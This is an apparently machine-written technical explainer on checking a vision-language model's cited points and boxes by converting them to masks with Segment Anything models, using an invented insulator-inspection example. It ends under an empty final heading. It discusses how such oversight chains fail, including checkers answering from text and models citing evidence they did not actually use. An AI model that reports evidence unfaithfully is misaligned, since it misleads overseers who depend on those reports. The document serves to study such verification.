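# Using promptable segmentation models to turn a model's points and boxes into regions that can be checked

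## Why a point or box is turned into a region

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns an answer in text. Many of these models can also return a point on the object that the answer is about, or a box around it. These coordinates serve as evidence because anyone who has the image can look there. But a program that checks the answer needs to know which pixels belong to the object, and a point or box doesn't specify them. A promptable segmentation model takes the image and a prompt, which here is a point, a box or a short phrase, and returns the pixels that make up the object at the prompt. The best known is Segment Anything, or SAM, which Meta released in 2023. A classifier or a second vision-language model can then judge whether those pixels match the first model's answer.

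### A cracked insulator

Electricity companies photograph their lines from drones and search the pictures for damaged insulators, the ceramic, glass or polymer bodies that hold a live wire away from its steel tower. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Power-LLaVA*, built a vision-language assistant for line inspection that works through dialogue with a person. Suppose that an assistant of this general kind reports a cracked insulator in one photograph and gives a point, 612 pixels from the left edge and 340 from the top. The claim then passes through four hands:

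1. The reporting model, which is the model under oversight, supplies the answer and the point.
2. The segmenter takes the photograph and the point and outlines the object there. This step is the conversion.
3. The checker looks at the outlined region and names what it shows, or accepts or rejects the words "cracked insulator".
4. The overseer reads the checker's verdict and acts on it, for instance by sending a repair crew.

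The overseer may be a person responsible for far more pictures than anyone could open, or a program that handles only text. Neither sees the photograph, so neither can notice unaided that the outline is around the wrong thing.

The photograph is invented, but a very similar chain exists. In *UniFunc3D*, Lin and Xu (2026) try to find the part of a room that a command refers to, such as the correct wall switch for "turn on the ceiling light". Their vision-language model searches a video of the room, names the part and gives points on it. SAM 3, a later version of Segment Anything, turns each point into a region. A program colours the region on the video frame, and the same vision-language model then checks it, answering yes only if the region is the intended part and leaves out the larger object to which the part belongs. Lin and Xu added this check because SAM 3 sometimes returns the larger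 object too. Unlike in the insulator case, one model is both reporter and checker, and the result is graded against a benchmark's reference annotations.

An outline also can't convey everything in the words "cracked insulator". *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) separates detection, which finds the insulator, from defect recognition, which identifies the type of damage and so guides maintenance decisions. Labelled examples of damage are scarce. A checker that looks at the outline and returns "insulator" has confirmed the detection but not the crack, and the decision to send a crew depends on the crack.

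### Point, box and mask as evidence

A point is a single pair of coordinates, so it can show where a target is but not how far it extends. *PointRL* (2026), a method for training models to point at things, has a scoring rule that tests only location. A point for a single target must fall inside the target's region, which the model cannot see. A pixel on the crack also lies on one disc of the insulator and on the whole string of discs, so the same point would be correct for any of these targets. *PointRL* needs a separate list of constraints for what membership in a region cannot settle, such as a relation to another object or the number of matching objects.

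The rule also relies on annotations, which the overseer lacks. *PointRL* takes its regions from existing annotations, so they do not depend on where the model points. A new drone photograph has no annotations. A segmenter can supply a region, but it draws that region from the point being checked, so checking whether the point lies inside is almost uninformative. The checker has to determine what the region is instead.

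A box gives an object's extent as well as its location. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), for example, prompts the model to put a tight box around each object essential to its reasoning, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000 across the image. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, one step on that scale is 4 pixels, which may be wider than a crack. Boxes are also familiar in power line inspection. The review *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025) lists several insulator studies whose detectors return them.

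A box usually includes background as well as the object. Suppose a string of insulator discs 200 pixels long and 20 wide hangs at 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around it covers 24,200 pixels, and the string fills 4,000 of them, about 17 percent, so a checker given this box sees mostly sky or steel. This is an extreme case, but in *LARD* (2023), a dataset of runway images for aircraft on approach, most runways fill between 20 and 80 percent of their boxes.

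Neighbouring objects are a bigger problem than sky, because they can make a wrong box look right. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) describes a filter for boxes around cars in a driving simulator, which kept a box if 10 percent of its pixels matched the right class. Large boxes passed even when they did not properly identify a car, since other objects inside them could supply the matching pixels. The fix was to require a match of more than 50 percent for any box that covers over 70 percent of the image.

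Rules for checking boxes are often lenient toward boxes that are too large. *Simple o3* (2025) tells the checking model to return "TRUE" if the box "matches or encompasses the target area/entity", so a box around the entire tower would pass when the target is the insulator. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the crops that models make when they zoom into a picture. It divides the overlap between crop and evidence by the area of the evidence and, separately, by the area of the crop, then keeps the larger result. A crop of the full picture would therefore score a perfect 1. This makes some sense because the paper aims to credit cautious, generous crops as well as tight ones, but the rule would be a poor way to find out which of six insulators the model meant.

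A mask can in principle avoid these problems. It is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 for every pixel in the region and a 0 for every pixel outside it. *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that work with individual objects, rates masks as the best choice for complex shapes, while boxes fit easily into a text answer. That convenience largely explains why reporting models give boxes. A box is four numbers, whereas a mask of a photograph 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has twelve million entries. Some models produce masks by passing a special token to an additional mask decoder. In *CoT Referring* (2025), the language model instead writes a box and marks sample points inside it as on or off the object. SAM then converts these into a mask, so there is no additional decoder to train.

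Turning a point or box into a region adds information that the model reporting the point or box did not supply. Going from a region to a box requires only a simple calculation. *RemoteSAM* (2025), a segmentation model for satellite and aerial images, obtains a box from a mask by taking the smallest and largest coordinates of its pixels. No formula can reverse this, because a great many masks share one box, and far more share one point. The segmenter has to choose among them using the image and what it learned in training about where objects end.

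A region gives the checker something definite to test: whether it contains the named thing, whether it contains anything else, and whether a piece is missing. The annotation rules for *SAM 3* (2025) are similar, in that a mask passes if it matches the given noun phrase and has no holes or other coverage faults. Whether the accepted masks cover every instance in the image is checked separately, because it can't be judged from a single mask. In an example from *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026), the request was for the objects that provide thermal insulation, and the mask covered both a blanket and a person. A human reviewer rejected the mask because it included the person, although the model used as a checker had accepted it. A point on the blanket would have given the reviewer no error to find.

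Checkers often receive the mask as an overlay, the original image with the mask drawn over it in colour. The overlay keeps the surroundings in view, so the checker can see that the coloured disc belongs to a string of discs.

### How to measure overlap

Two measures of agreement between regions recur throughout this field. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. Dice is twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the two areas. *A Defect Dataset for Electrode Coating Manufacturing* applies both to masks of flaws in battery electrodes, and writes them, for regions A and B, as

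IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count pixels. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted 10 pixels sideways, the old and new boxes share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000. The IoU is 9,000 / 11,000, or 0.82, and Dice is 18,000 / 20,000, or 0.90. Each measure can be calculated from the other with the relation Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which *Optimal Anisotropic Guided Filtering in retinal fundus imaging* uses for blood vessels in the eye. The two measures rank masks in the same order of closeness to a reference, but Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial, so a Dice of 0.90 in one study and an IoU of 0.82 in another may describe the same quality.

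The same error lowers IoU much more for a small object. A 20-by-20-pixel box that shifts sideways by 10 pixels has an IoU of only 0.33. Researchers also tend to use an IoU threshold to decide whether a box is correct. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) counts a box as a hit if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the 100-pixel box could shift by 33 pixels, about a third of its width, and still count.

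Neither measure accounts for which pixels matter. If an insulator covers 10,000 pixels and its crack covers 100, a mask that leaves out exactly the crack has an IoU of 0.99 with the full insulator. Both measures also need a correct region to compare against. Researchers have one for benchmark images, but the overseer of a new photograph doesn't, so the overseer has to rely on the segmenter's usual IoU on benchmarks.

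### Three models to rely on

To decide whether to believe one model, the overseer now depends on three. The reporting model locates the object, the segmenter outlines it, and the checker identifies it. Each can fail on its own. For example, the point may sit on the neighbouring insulator, the outline may take in the whole string, or the checker may label a shadow as a crack. The overseer cannot tell from a "rejected" verdict alone which of these happened.

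A segmenter prompted with a point or box never receives the words of the claim. It will outline an undamaged insulator as readily as a cracked one, or a bird if the point lands on a bird. This has some value, because wording that misleads the other two models cannot mislead the segmenter directly. A segmenter loses this protection when its prompt is a short phrase, which SAM 3 accepts.

A checker built on a vision-language model does receive the words, and it may rely on them. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), on models that judge the outputs of other models, notes that such judges can answer from text alone. On VL-RewardBench, giving them the image raises their accuracy by under 5 percent. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the strongest model reaches 75 to 80 percent, while humans exceed 90. These benchmarks ask judges to compare answers rather than inspect masks, so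 the figures do not carry over directly, but they are reason enough not to assume that a checker relies on the image. The paper itself focuses on the opposite mistake, concluding that a judge ignores the image when it does use it. Auditors test a judge by altering the image and watching whether its decision changes. If the judge cannot perceive the alteration, it scores as low as one that ignores the image, and an overseer could discard a good checker as a result.

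### Three claims behind one mask

If every step goes well and the checker accepts the mask, the overseer might draw any of three conclusions, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim is that the photograph shows a cracked insulator at the marked place. A stronger claim, about the reporting model's output, is that the model located the insulator, so its point picks out this object. The last claim is that the model used this insulator to reach its answer, and would have answered differently, or at least less reliably, without it.

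If a model's point correctly locates a cracked insulator, the photograph must contain one. But the photograph may also contain a cracked insulator when the point lies on empty sky beside it. Whether the model used the crack to reach its answer is a separate question. It might guess "cracked" because the line looks old and only then find an insulator to point at. It might also notice the crack, reason correctly from it and write down the wrong coordinates.

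*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the image regions linked to an answer's words after the prediction from the image evidence the model relied on during prediction. Instructions can blur this distinction. The prompt in *Thinking with Visual Grounding* asks for boxes only around objects "critical for justifying your answer". This request does not ensure that the model used every object it boxes, though readers will naturally assume that it did.

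Experiments confirm that a model can answer correctly without locating the evidence, or vice versa. Li and colleagues compared models' crops against evidence boxes drawn by experts. On their reasoning questions, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, gave the right answer without a crop on the evidence 18 percent of the time, and a wrong answer despite a good crop 13 percent of the time. These percentages are imprecise because there were only about a hundred such questions.

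A model can locate the right region and answer correctly without having used that region to reach its answer, so researchers have to change the image to test whether it did. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaced a model's chosen crop with a misplaced one, measured how much the answer changed, and found that the models' answers largely did not depend on the visual evidence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared images that differ by a single object. Some written explanations omitted an object whose removal changed the prediction a lot, and others mentioned one whose removal barely changed it.

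Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran the test closest to the insulator case. They trained small video models to cite boxes, blacked out the cited boxes, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. For one model on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects, blacking out the cited boxes made 16.5 percent of correct answers wrong, compared with 7.7 percent for the control. On NExT-QA, a set of real videos, the same model's figures were 2.8 and 2.5 percent. The difference on NExT-QA stayed close to zero even among answers where every cited box matched an object detector's, so badly placed boxes do not explain it. The model may not have used the box, or it may have used it and, once the box was black, found the same object in another frame. The test cannot separate these two explanations. A single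 photograph has no other frames, but it may well show a second cracked insulator that the model could use instead.

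## How a segmenter turns a point or box into a mask

SAM's image encoder turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, and its prompt encoder turns the point or box into vectors of the same length. A mask decoder combines the two into a score for every location, and a threshold turns the scores into a mask. *Segment Anything* (2023) defines the model's task as returning a "valid" mask for any prompt. A mask is valid if it reasonably outlines at least one object that the prompt could refer to, even if the prompt was meant to indicate a different one.

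### From coordinates to pixels

The image encoder is a large neural network that runs once per image, before any prompt arrives. The software first shrinks the photograph until its longer side is 1,024 pixels, then pads the shorter side to make a square. If the insulator photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, it shrinks to 1,024 by 768, and the point at (612, 340) moves to about (157, 87). The encoder outputs a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 256 numbers in each. Each cell covers about 62 by 62 pixels of the original photograph.

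The prompt encoder works from coordinates alone. It represents a point as 256 numbers by adding a code for the point's location to a learned vector that marks it as "foreground" (to include) or "background" (to leave out). It represents a box as two such vectors, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right. The decoder receives only these two labelled corners, not a crop of the image, and the design does not confine the mask to the inside of the box.

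The mask decoder adds one or more output tokens, which are learned vectors that will each become a mask. In each of its two layers, the prompt vectors and output tokens exchange information with one another and draw information from the image grid, and the grid then draws information from them. Next, the decoder enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 cells with 32 numbers each, and converts the output token into a vector w, also of 32 numbers. The score at location (x, y) is the product of w with the image features f there:

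s(x, y) = w · f(x, y)

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 that the location belongs to the object. The software enlarges the 256-by-256 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and keeps every pixel whose score is above the threshold, which is 0 by default. Each grid cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of the drone photograph, so a crack 4 pixels wide takes up only a quarter of a cell's width.

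Only the prompt encoder and the decoder have to run again for a new prompt. Mintun and colleagues measured this step at about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so an overseer can quickly try many prompts on one photograph.

### A point on a shirt

A point on a man's chest could refer to the man, his shirt or perhaps a pocket. *Segment Anything* reports that a model with a single output averages the valid masks, and the result may outline neither the man nor the shirt well. SAM therefore has three output tokens, which produce three candidate masks at once. Three are usually enough because objects seldom nest more than three deep, as whole, part and subpart, like the man, the shirt and the pocket.

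The three outputs learn to differ because of how the training handles errors. Each training prompt comes with one reference mask g. SAM computes a loss, a measure of error, between g and each candidate m, and the training adjusts the network only for the candidate with the smallest loss:

L = min( L(m₁, g), L(m₂, g), L(m₃, g) )

If g is the man, and the losses are 0.9 for the pocket, 0.6 for the shirt and 0.1 for the man, only the output that drew the man improves. When another training example marks a shirt, only the output that drew the shirt improves. No output is penalized for drawing a real object that the annotation left out. This trains SAM to include the right mask among the three, but not to identify which one a given prompt refers to.

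A small additional network estimates each candidate mask's IoU with the object it covers, and a pipeline that needs a single mask normally takes the candidate with the highest estimate. This predicted IoU depends on the image and the prompt but not on the reporting model's answer, so the segmenter determines how much of the scene the point refers to.

A mask can mislead the overseer whether it covers part of an object or the whole object. Suppose the reporting model answers that the man is a referee and points at his striped shirt. If the shirt's mask has the highest predicted IoU, the overseer sees only a shirt outlined and may reject "referee", although the point was on the referee. Suppose instead that the model answers that the shirt is torn, and the segmenter outlines the whole man. The overseer may accept the answer because the torn shirt is inside the mask, but the mask would have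 been the same if the model had pointed at the man's trousers.

### What a high predicted IoU means

What the predicted IoU measures depends on how Meta trained it, which changed between versions. It may therefore not be a reliable confidence score for the conversion.

In the original SAM, the loss includes the error of the IoU estimate, and only the candidate with the smallest loss affects training. As the recipe is described, a candidate's score is corrected only when that candidate was the best match. Training therefore teaches the model to estimate how closely a mask fits when it is at the right level, but teaches it little about how often the level is wrong. All three candidates for the point on the shirt could score 0.95, and all three scores would be reasonable.

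Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, trained the scores of all candidates against the reference to help the model learn when a mask might be bad. They also switched from squared error to absolute error, which is minimised by predicting the median. This can favour one of two nested objects, such as a man and his shirt. In an idealised case, the shirt covers 40 percent of the man's pixels, and the reference mask for points on the shirt is the shirt 60 percent of the time and the man otherwise. A perfect outline of the shirt then has an IoU of 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0.4 in the rest, so its median is 1. A perfect outline of the man has an IoU of 0.4 in 60 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, so its median is 0.4. The shirt would score far higher because the training data contained more shirts.

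Neither version's score, therefore, measures whether the mask shows what the reporting model was referring to, though a low score is still a sign that the outline may be bad. When Mintun and colleagues built SAM's training data, they also tested each mask's stability, keeping it only if it stayed nearly the same when they moved the probability threshold slightly above and below 0.5. An overseer could run this test on a new photograph because it needs no reference mask. But it would not show whether the point or box refers to the man or the shirt, since both outlines may be equally stable.

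### Good outlines of the wrong extent

Several results in *Segment Anything* suggest that SAM's errors from a single point come more from choosing the wrong extent than from drawing edges inaccurately. Professional annotators corrected about 50,000 masks that SAM had generated automatically and that had passed filters for predicted IoU and stability. In 94 percent of cases, the IoU between the mask before and after correction exceeded 0.9, so the annotators found little to fix. The masks did not have to match a requested object, so any mask that outlined something had an acceptable extent.

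The results are much worse when there is one particular object to find. In a test on images of people, SAM's mean IoU from one randomly placed point was 54.4 percent for people annotators perceived as feminine and 55.7 percent for those perceived as masculine. With three points, both figures rose to about 90 percent. SAM can evidently outline a person very well, but a single random point is often not enough for it to do so.

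Mintun and colleagues also compared SAM with RITM, an earlier interactive segmenter, on 23 datasets, using one point at the centre of each object. SAM's highest-ranked mask had a higher mean IoU on 16 of them. When they instead used the reference mask to pick the best of SAM's three candidates, SAM scored higher on all 23. They call this an "oracle" result because it depends on knowing the correct answer. Human annotators, who rated masks from 1 to 10, gave SAM average ratings between 7 and 9, including on datasets where its IoU was lower than RITM's. This is a concern for any checker that judges only whether a mask looks good, because it would accept a neat outline of the shirt even if the claim were about the man.

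The intended region may also be missing from the candidates. *Segment Anything* offers three candidates because three cover most common cases. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants only the skin of a face. Even the candidate that covered the whole face included the hair, so none of the three matched what the user wanted. *Semantic-SAM* (2023), which presents a rival model, reports that SAM's three masks sometimes include duplicates. For a cracked insulator, the candidates might be the disc, the string and the string again, with none for the crack.

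An overseer could pass all three candidate masks to the checker and accept the claim if any of them matches. Some correct points that would fail with a single mask would then pass, but a false claim would also get three chances to pass. If the checker wrongly accepts 5 percent of masks, and its errors on the three are independent, it would accept at least one of them 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³). Errors on nested masks of the same scene are probably not independent, so the true rate is likely lower, but it would still be above 5 percent if the checker sometimes wrongly accepts an extra mask after rejecting the first.

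A better remedy is a more specific prompt. A background point on the man's face would exclude the man and leave the shirt, while a box around the entire man would make the shirt an unlikely reading. Ravi and colleagues compared clicks and boxes on 17 video datasets by prompting SAM 2 on the first frame and letting it follow the object. On a standard video score that averages region and boundary accuracy, one click scored 64.7, three clicks 75.3 and a box 74.4, so a box worked nearly as well as three clicks. A perfect mask on the first frame scored 79.3, and the remaining errors must come from following the object rather than identifying it.

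### SAM 2, SAM 3 and SAM 3.1

SAM 2 extended SAM to video. It stores features of earlier frames and the masks it predicted for them in a memory, which helps it find the same object in the next frame. On a single photograph this memory is empty, and SAM 2 behaves much like SAM. It has the same prompt encoder but a new, faster image encoder that passes finer-grained features directly to the decoder. Ravi and colleagues report that SAM 2 processes images six times as fast as SAM.

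SAM 2's new design by itself did little to improve masks from single points on ordinary photographs. When trained on the same images as SAM, SAM 2 had the same mean IoU from one click, 60.8 percent, on the image datasets in the original benchmark. Adding video data to the training raised this to 63.3 percent. On individual frames from 14 further video datasets, the increase over SAM was much larger, from 59.1 to 69.6 percent.

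Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025. It combines a tracker modelled on SAM 2 with a new detector, which finds every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". The two parts share an image encoder. The tracker still produces three masks for a point on an ambiguous object and selects the one with the highest confidence, so the segmenter determines the mask's extent.

Phrases can be ambiguous too. For example, "mouse" may mean an animal or a device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. *SAM 3* reports that, without special treatment, the detector tended to return several conflicting interpretations at once. As with the three candidates for a point, the model therefore produces parallel outputs, in this case two, and training adjusts only the one with the lower loss. A classifier learns to predict which of the two will be right.

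SAM 3.1 was released on 27 March 2026, according to Meta's *SAM 3* repository. The main change is Object Multiplex, a memory that tracked objects share, whereas SAM 3 tracks each object separately. The *SAM 3.1* model card reports that the model is about seven times faster when tracking 128 objects on one H100 graphics processor, and that it does better on six of seven video benchmarks. These improvements are in tracking, so they give no reason to expect a better mask from one point on a single photograph.

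### One click and five clicks

The *SAM 3* paper compares the first three versions of SAM on SA-37, which combines the 23 datasets from the original SAM paper with the 14 video datasets that Ravi and colleagues added. The table shows mean IoU, in percent.

| Model | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 1 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

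SAM 2.1 is an improved release of SAM 2. With one click, SAM 3 is no better than SAM 2.1, and both score about eight points above the original SAM. The earlier breakdown suggests that much of this gain comes from video frames, so an overseer of drone photographs should probably expect a smaller gain. Going from one click to five adds 19 points for SAM 3, more than twice the one-click gain over the original SAM.

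The left-hand column applies to a reporting model that gives one point, and giving five points would not be enough to get the results in the right-hand column. In simulated interactive segmentation, the setting for which Meta trains these models, each further click goes where the previous mask was wrong. The simulator finds these errors by comparing the mask with the reference, then places a background click on an area the mask wrongly includes or a foreground click on an area it misses. Someone who can see the photograph and knows which object they mean can do the same by eye. The overseer can't find the errors either way, and a reporting model that gives all its points before any mask exists can't correct a mask.

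A mean IoU of 66 percent can come from a mixture of good and bad masks, so a typical mask may not be about two-thirds right. For example, if 60 percent of masks had an IoU of 0.9 and the other 40 percent outlined the wrong extent, with an IoU of 0.3, the mean would be 0.66. We can't tell the true distribution from the benchmark average, but the results on people and the oracle comparison both suggest a mixture like this one. That is worse for the overseer than a uniform loss of quality, because the bad masks are clean outlines of the wrong thing and can't be identified by their edges.

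The one-click figures also depend on the click landing on the target. Mintun and colleagues placed their clicks at the centre of the reference mask by default. A reporting model's points can be inaccurate, which adds a source of error.

### Two readings of a box

In SAM and SAM 2, a box is a prompt for one object. SAM 3 can use a box this way too, as a visual prompt, or it can use the box as an exemplar, which is an example of the kind of object to find. It then returns a mask for every similar object in the image. For example, a box around one dog, used as an exemplar, produces masks of all the dogs.

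SAM 3 can treat a box as a visual prompt or as an exemplar. For a visual prompt, the coordinates show where the object is. For an exemplar, SAM 3 also extracts the visual features inside the box, combines them with the position and an "include" or "exclude" label, and searches the whole image for matches. The model uses a hard switch between a mode for concepts and a mode for individual objects.

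In the insulator case, the reporting model claims that a particular insulator has a crack. Suppose the photograph shows six insulators and the crack is in the fourth, but the reporting model puts its box around the second. If the segmenter treats the box as a visual prompt, it returns a mask of the second insulator, and a good checker will find no crack there. If it treats the box as an exemplar, it returns masks of all six. The checker may then find the crack in the fourth and accept the claim, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the reporting model had located the crack. The checker would have tested only whether any insulator in the photograph has a crack, which doesn't depend on where the box is.

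An exemplar can suit a claim about a whole category, such as "there are six insulators". It also finds similar objects well. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, *SAM 3* reports an average precision of 76.8 with a single exemplar box and 58.8 with a phrase, on images that contain the object. But a pipeline that checks a claim about one object should use the visual-prompt reading, or at least discard every mask except the one that best fits the box. Anyone who replaces SAM 2 with SAM 3 in a pipeline should confirm which reading the new code applies, because the input is four coordinates either way.

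Users can also combine a box with a phrase, but both must describe the same category. *SAM 3* states that the model's behaviour is otherwise undefined, and gives the example of the phrase "fish" with exemplar boxes around only the tail. Combining "insulator" with a box around only the crack would be the same mistake.

### Whether the segmenter can return nothing

If the reporting model's point is on empty sky, the most helpful result would be no mask at all. For phrases, SAM 3 has a mechanism for this. The detector proposes up to 200 candidate objects and scores each one as a product of two probabilities:

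p(candidate matches phrase) = p(candidate matches phrase | phrase applies somewhere in the image) × p(phrase applies somewhere in the image)

The second factor is the presence score, which all the candidates in an image share. If a candidate has a match score of 0.9 but the presence score is 0.3, its final score is 0.27. The *SAM 3* evaluation counts only candidates above 0.5. No candidate in this image can score higher than 0.3, so none would count, and the result for the image would be no match.

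SAM 3 is often right about whether the thing a phrase names is in the image, but less often than people are. *SAM 3* measures this with a correlation between predicted and actual presence, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and human annotators scored 0.94. A model apparently needs many training examples of absent things before it can detect absence reliably. Some of these examples are hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent but easy to imagine in the picture. In a smaller experiment, increasing the number of hard negatives from none to 30 per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68.

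Training on points and boxes for a single object includes no examples where the correct answer is an empty mask. In the original SAM, every training prompt comes from a real mask, and the task requires a valid mask in return. Ravi and colleagues state that SAM always has a valid object to segment when it receives a positive prompt. The mask could in principle be empty if every pixel scored below the threshold, but a point on the sky will typically produce a mask of the sky, or of something near the point.

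SAM 2 comes closer. An object in a video can disappear behind something else, so the decoder also outputs an occlusion score, which estimates whether the object is visible in the current frame. *MoSAM* (2025) explains that a score of 0 or more means the object is present, and *Zero-shot capability of SAM-family models for bone segmentation in CT scans* (2024) notes that this output allows an empty prediction. But the score is meant to estimate whether an object that SAM 2 is already following is still in view. In training, the clicks that introduce an object come from its reference mask, so the object is always present in the frame that is clicked. Training therefore did not prepare the model to give a low score for a point on a single photograph, and the lack of a low score would not show that the point is on anything relevant.

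When SAM 3's detector handles a point or box for one object in a single image, the target is assumed to be there, so the presence score is set to 1. This assumption is sensible for a person who clicks on something they can see, but an overseer doesn't yet know whether the target is there. An exemplar box could in principle yield no masks if no candidate scored high enough, but *SAM 3* tests single exemplars only on images that contain the object.

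No version reliably indicates that nothing is there when the prompt is a point or a box that stands for one object. A returned mask is therefore no evidence for the claim, and the checker must be able to reject masks of sky, steel and anything else that a stray point can produce.

A phrase prompt can fill part of this gap. If the overseer's program also gives SAM 3 the phrase "insulator", the masks do not depend on the reporting model's point, so testing whether the point lies inside one of them is informative. However, the segmenter then receives words from the claim, and the method works only for things that SAM 3 recognises by name. *SAM 3* lists fine-grained concepts from specialised fields, such as aircraft types and medical terms, among its weaknesses, and "cracked insulator" may well be another. The plain word "insulator" is a safer prompt, but the checker must still determine whether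 the insulator is cracked.

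## How small changes in the point or box alter the mask

Researchers usually test segmenters with ideal prompts, which they calculate from the reference mask. The ideal box is the tight box, the smallest upright box that contains every pixel of the object. For the ideal point, *Domain Adaptation of SAM 2.1 for Building-Component Segmentation in Image-Based 3D Reconstruction* (2026) uses the pixel inside the object that is farthest from its edge. This pixel lies on the object even if the object is ring-shaped, and the rule picks the same pixel every time. The paper uses this rule so that its scores reflect mask quality rather than the ability to find the objects.

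The overseer's prompt comes from the reporting model and may be several pixels off. In experiments with inaccurate boxes, small errors lower the average mask quality only slightly. But some masks get much worse, and the accuracy of the box poorly predicts which ones.

### Boxes from 2,500 people

Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, collected boxes from ordinary people to see how natural inaccuracies in the boxes affect SAM and related models. They picked 50 objects from each of ten datasets, seven of general images and three of medical images, and had 50 people draw a box around each object. This produced 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people, half of them on desktop computers and half on phones.

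Participants drew from memory because an outline of the target on the screen would have influenced where they drew. Each person saw the plain image for three seconds, then the target with everything else greyed out for another three, and then drew one rectangle on the full image.

On the COCO photographs, for example, masks from the largest version of the original SAM had a mean IoU of 88.6 percent with tight boxes and 85.1 percent with people's boxes, so human inaccuracy lowered the mean by only 3.5 points. But the standard deviation between people, averaged over the images, was 12.6 points, so two people who boxed the same object could get noticeably different masks. Across the study, Moskalenko and colleagues put the typical spread between users at about 15 percent IoU.

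People's boxes were fairly accurate. To measure this, the study uses a loss that is 0 for a perfect box and grows as the box gets worse:

L = 1 − IoU + d²/c² + αv

Here IoU measures the overlap between the person's box and the tight box, d is the distance between their centres, and c is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both. The last term penalises wrong proportions. Moskalenko and colleagues fitted a Gamma distribution with shape 1.789 and scale 0.121 to the losses, which gives a mean loss of 0.22. Because the distance and proportion penalties are never negative, the mean box IoU implied by this fit is at least 0.78.

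More accurate boxes tended to give better masks, but the relationship was weak. On most of the datasets, the rank correlation between box accuracy and mask quality was at most about 0.4 on average. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the boxes by accuracy also ranks the masks by quality, and 0 would mean no such relationship. At 0.4, the order of the boxes explains about 16 percent of the variation in the order of the masks (0.4²). The clearest exception was ACDC, a set of heart scans, where the objects are simple and look alike.

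This is probably partly because these boxes were all reasonably good. Box accuracy matters a great deal once very bad boxes are included, as the noise experiments below show. But among boxes a careful person might draw, the tightest often doesn't give the best mask.

### The worst and best plausible boxes

Testing fifty boxes per object can't reveal every possible failure, because a box has four coordinates and an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels allows about a trillion combinations. Moskalenko and colleagues reduced this to about a million by keeping the box centred on the object and changing only its width and height. They tested all of these boxes on a few objects and plotted the IoUs as a heatmap.

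The heatmaps contain broad areas where any box gives a good mask. These areas end abruptly, and some have holes where the mask is much worse. In several cases, moving one side of the box by one pixel changed the mask substantially.

Moskalenko and colleagues think the models have overfitted to the artificial boxes used in training, which are tight with a little random jitter. The decoder's threshold may also contribute. If every pixel of a neighbouring insulator disc has a score just below 0, a tiny change in the prompt could push the whole disc above the threshold at once.

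The full method, BREPS, searches for the worst box without trying them all. It starts from the tight box and keeps the image and the segmenter fixed. It then calculates how the mask's error would change if each coordinate moved slightly, moves the coordinates in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this for 50 steps. Left alone, the search would simply push the box off the object. BREPS therefore maximises a sum of two terms:

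D + 0.1 × log p(L)

D is the Dice loss, which rises as the mask gets worse. p(L) is the probability density of the box's loss under the curve fitted to people's boxes. A box very unlike those a person would draw has a low p(L), so the search avoids it. To find the best box instead, the method reverses the sign of D.

For SAM 2.1 Hiera-L, the largest version of SAM 2.1, the mean IoU on the COCO-MVal set was 87.8 percent with tight boxes, 59.8 with the worst plausible boxes and 90.1 with the best. Over all models and datasets, the worst boxes lowered the IoU by about 30 points compared with tight boxes, and the best ones raised it by about 3.

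Newer models were not steadier. The largest original SAM started from almost the same score on COCO-MVal but fell only to 74.7 percent. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, it fell from 78.0 to 49.2 percent, while SAM 2.1 Hiera-L fell from 75.9 to 23.4 percent. An overseer who upgrades the segmenter for its better benchmark scores may get one whose score drops further with an unlucky box.

BREPS finds these worst-case boxes using the reference mask and the segmenter's internal gradients, whereas a reporting model's ordinary mistakes have no particular tendency to match them. The search can also miss even worse boxes because it follows the slope from one starting point. Its measure of plausibility is rough, since it treats a box that is too large and a box shifted to the left as equally human if they have the same loss, although people may make one of these errors more often. It is somewhat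 reassuring that a statistical test did not distinguish between real boxes and boxes sampled from the fitted curve.

SAM 3 is not among the 15 models in the study. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026) compares it with SAM 2 on recordings of eyes and finds that the centre of the segmented pupil jitters more from one sample to the next with SAM 3, even when both models receive visual prompts. This comparison tests steadiness over time and does not directly measure how sensitive SAM 3 is to changes in a point or box, but it is a reason not to assume that the newer model is steadier.

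### Random noise of a known size

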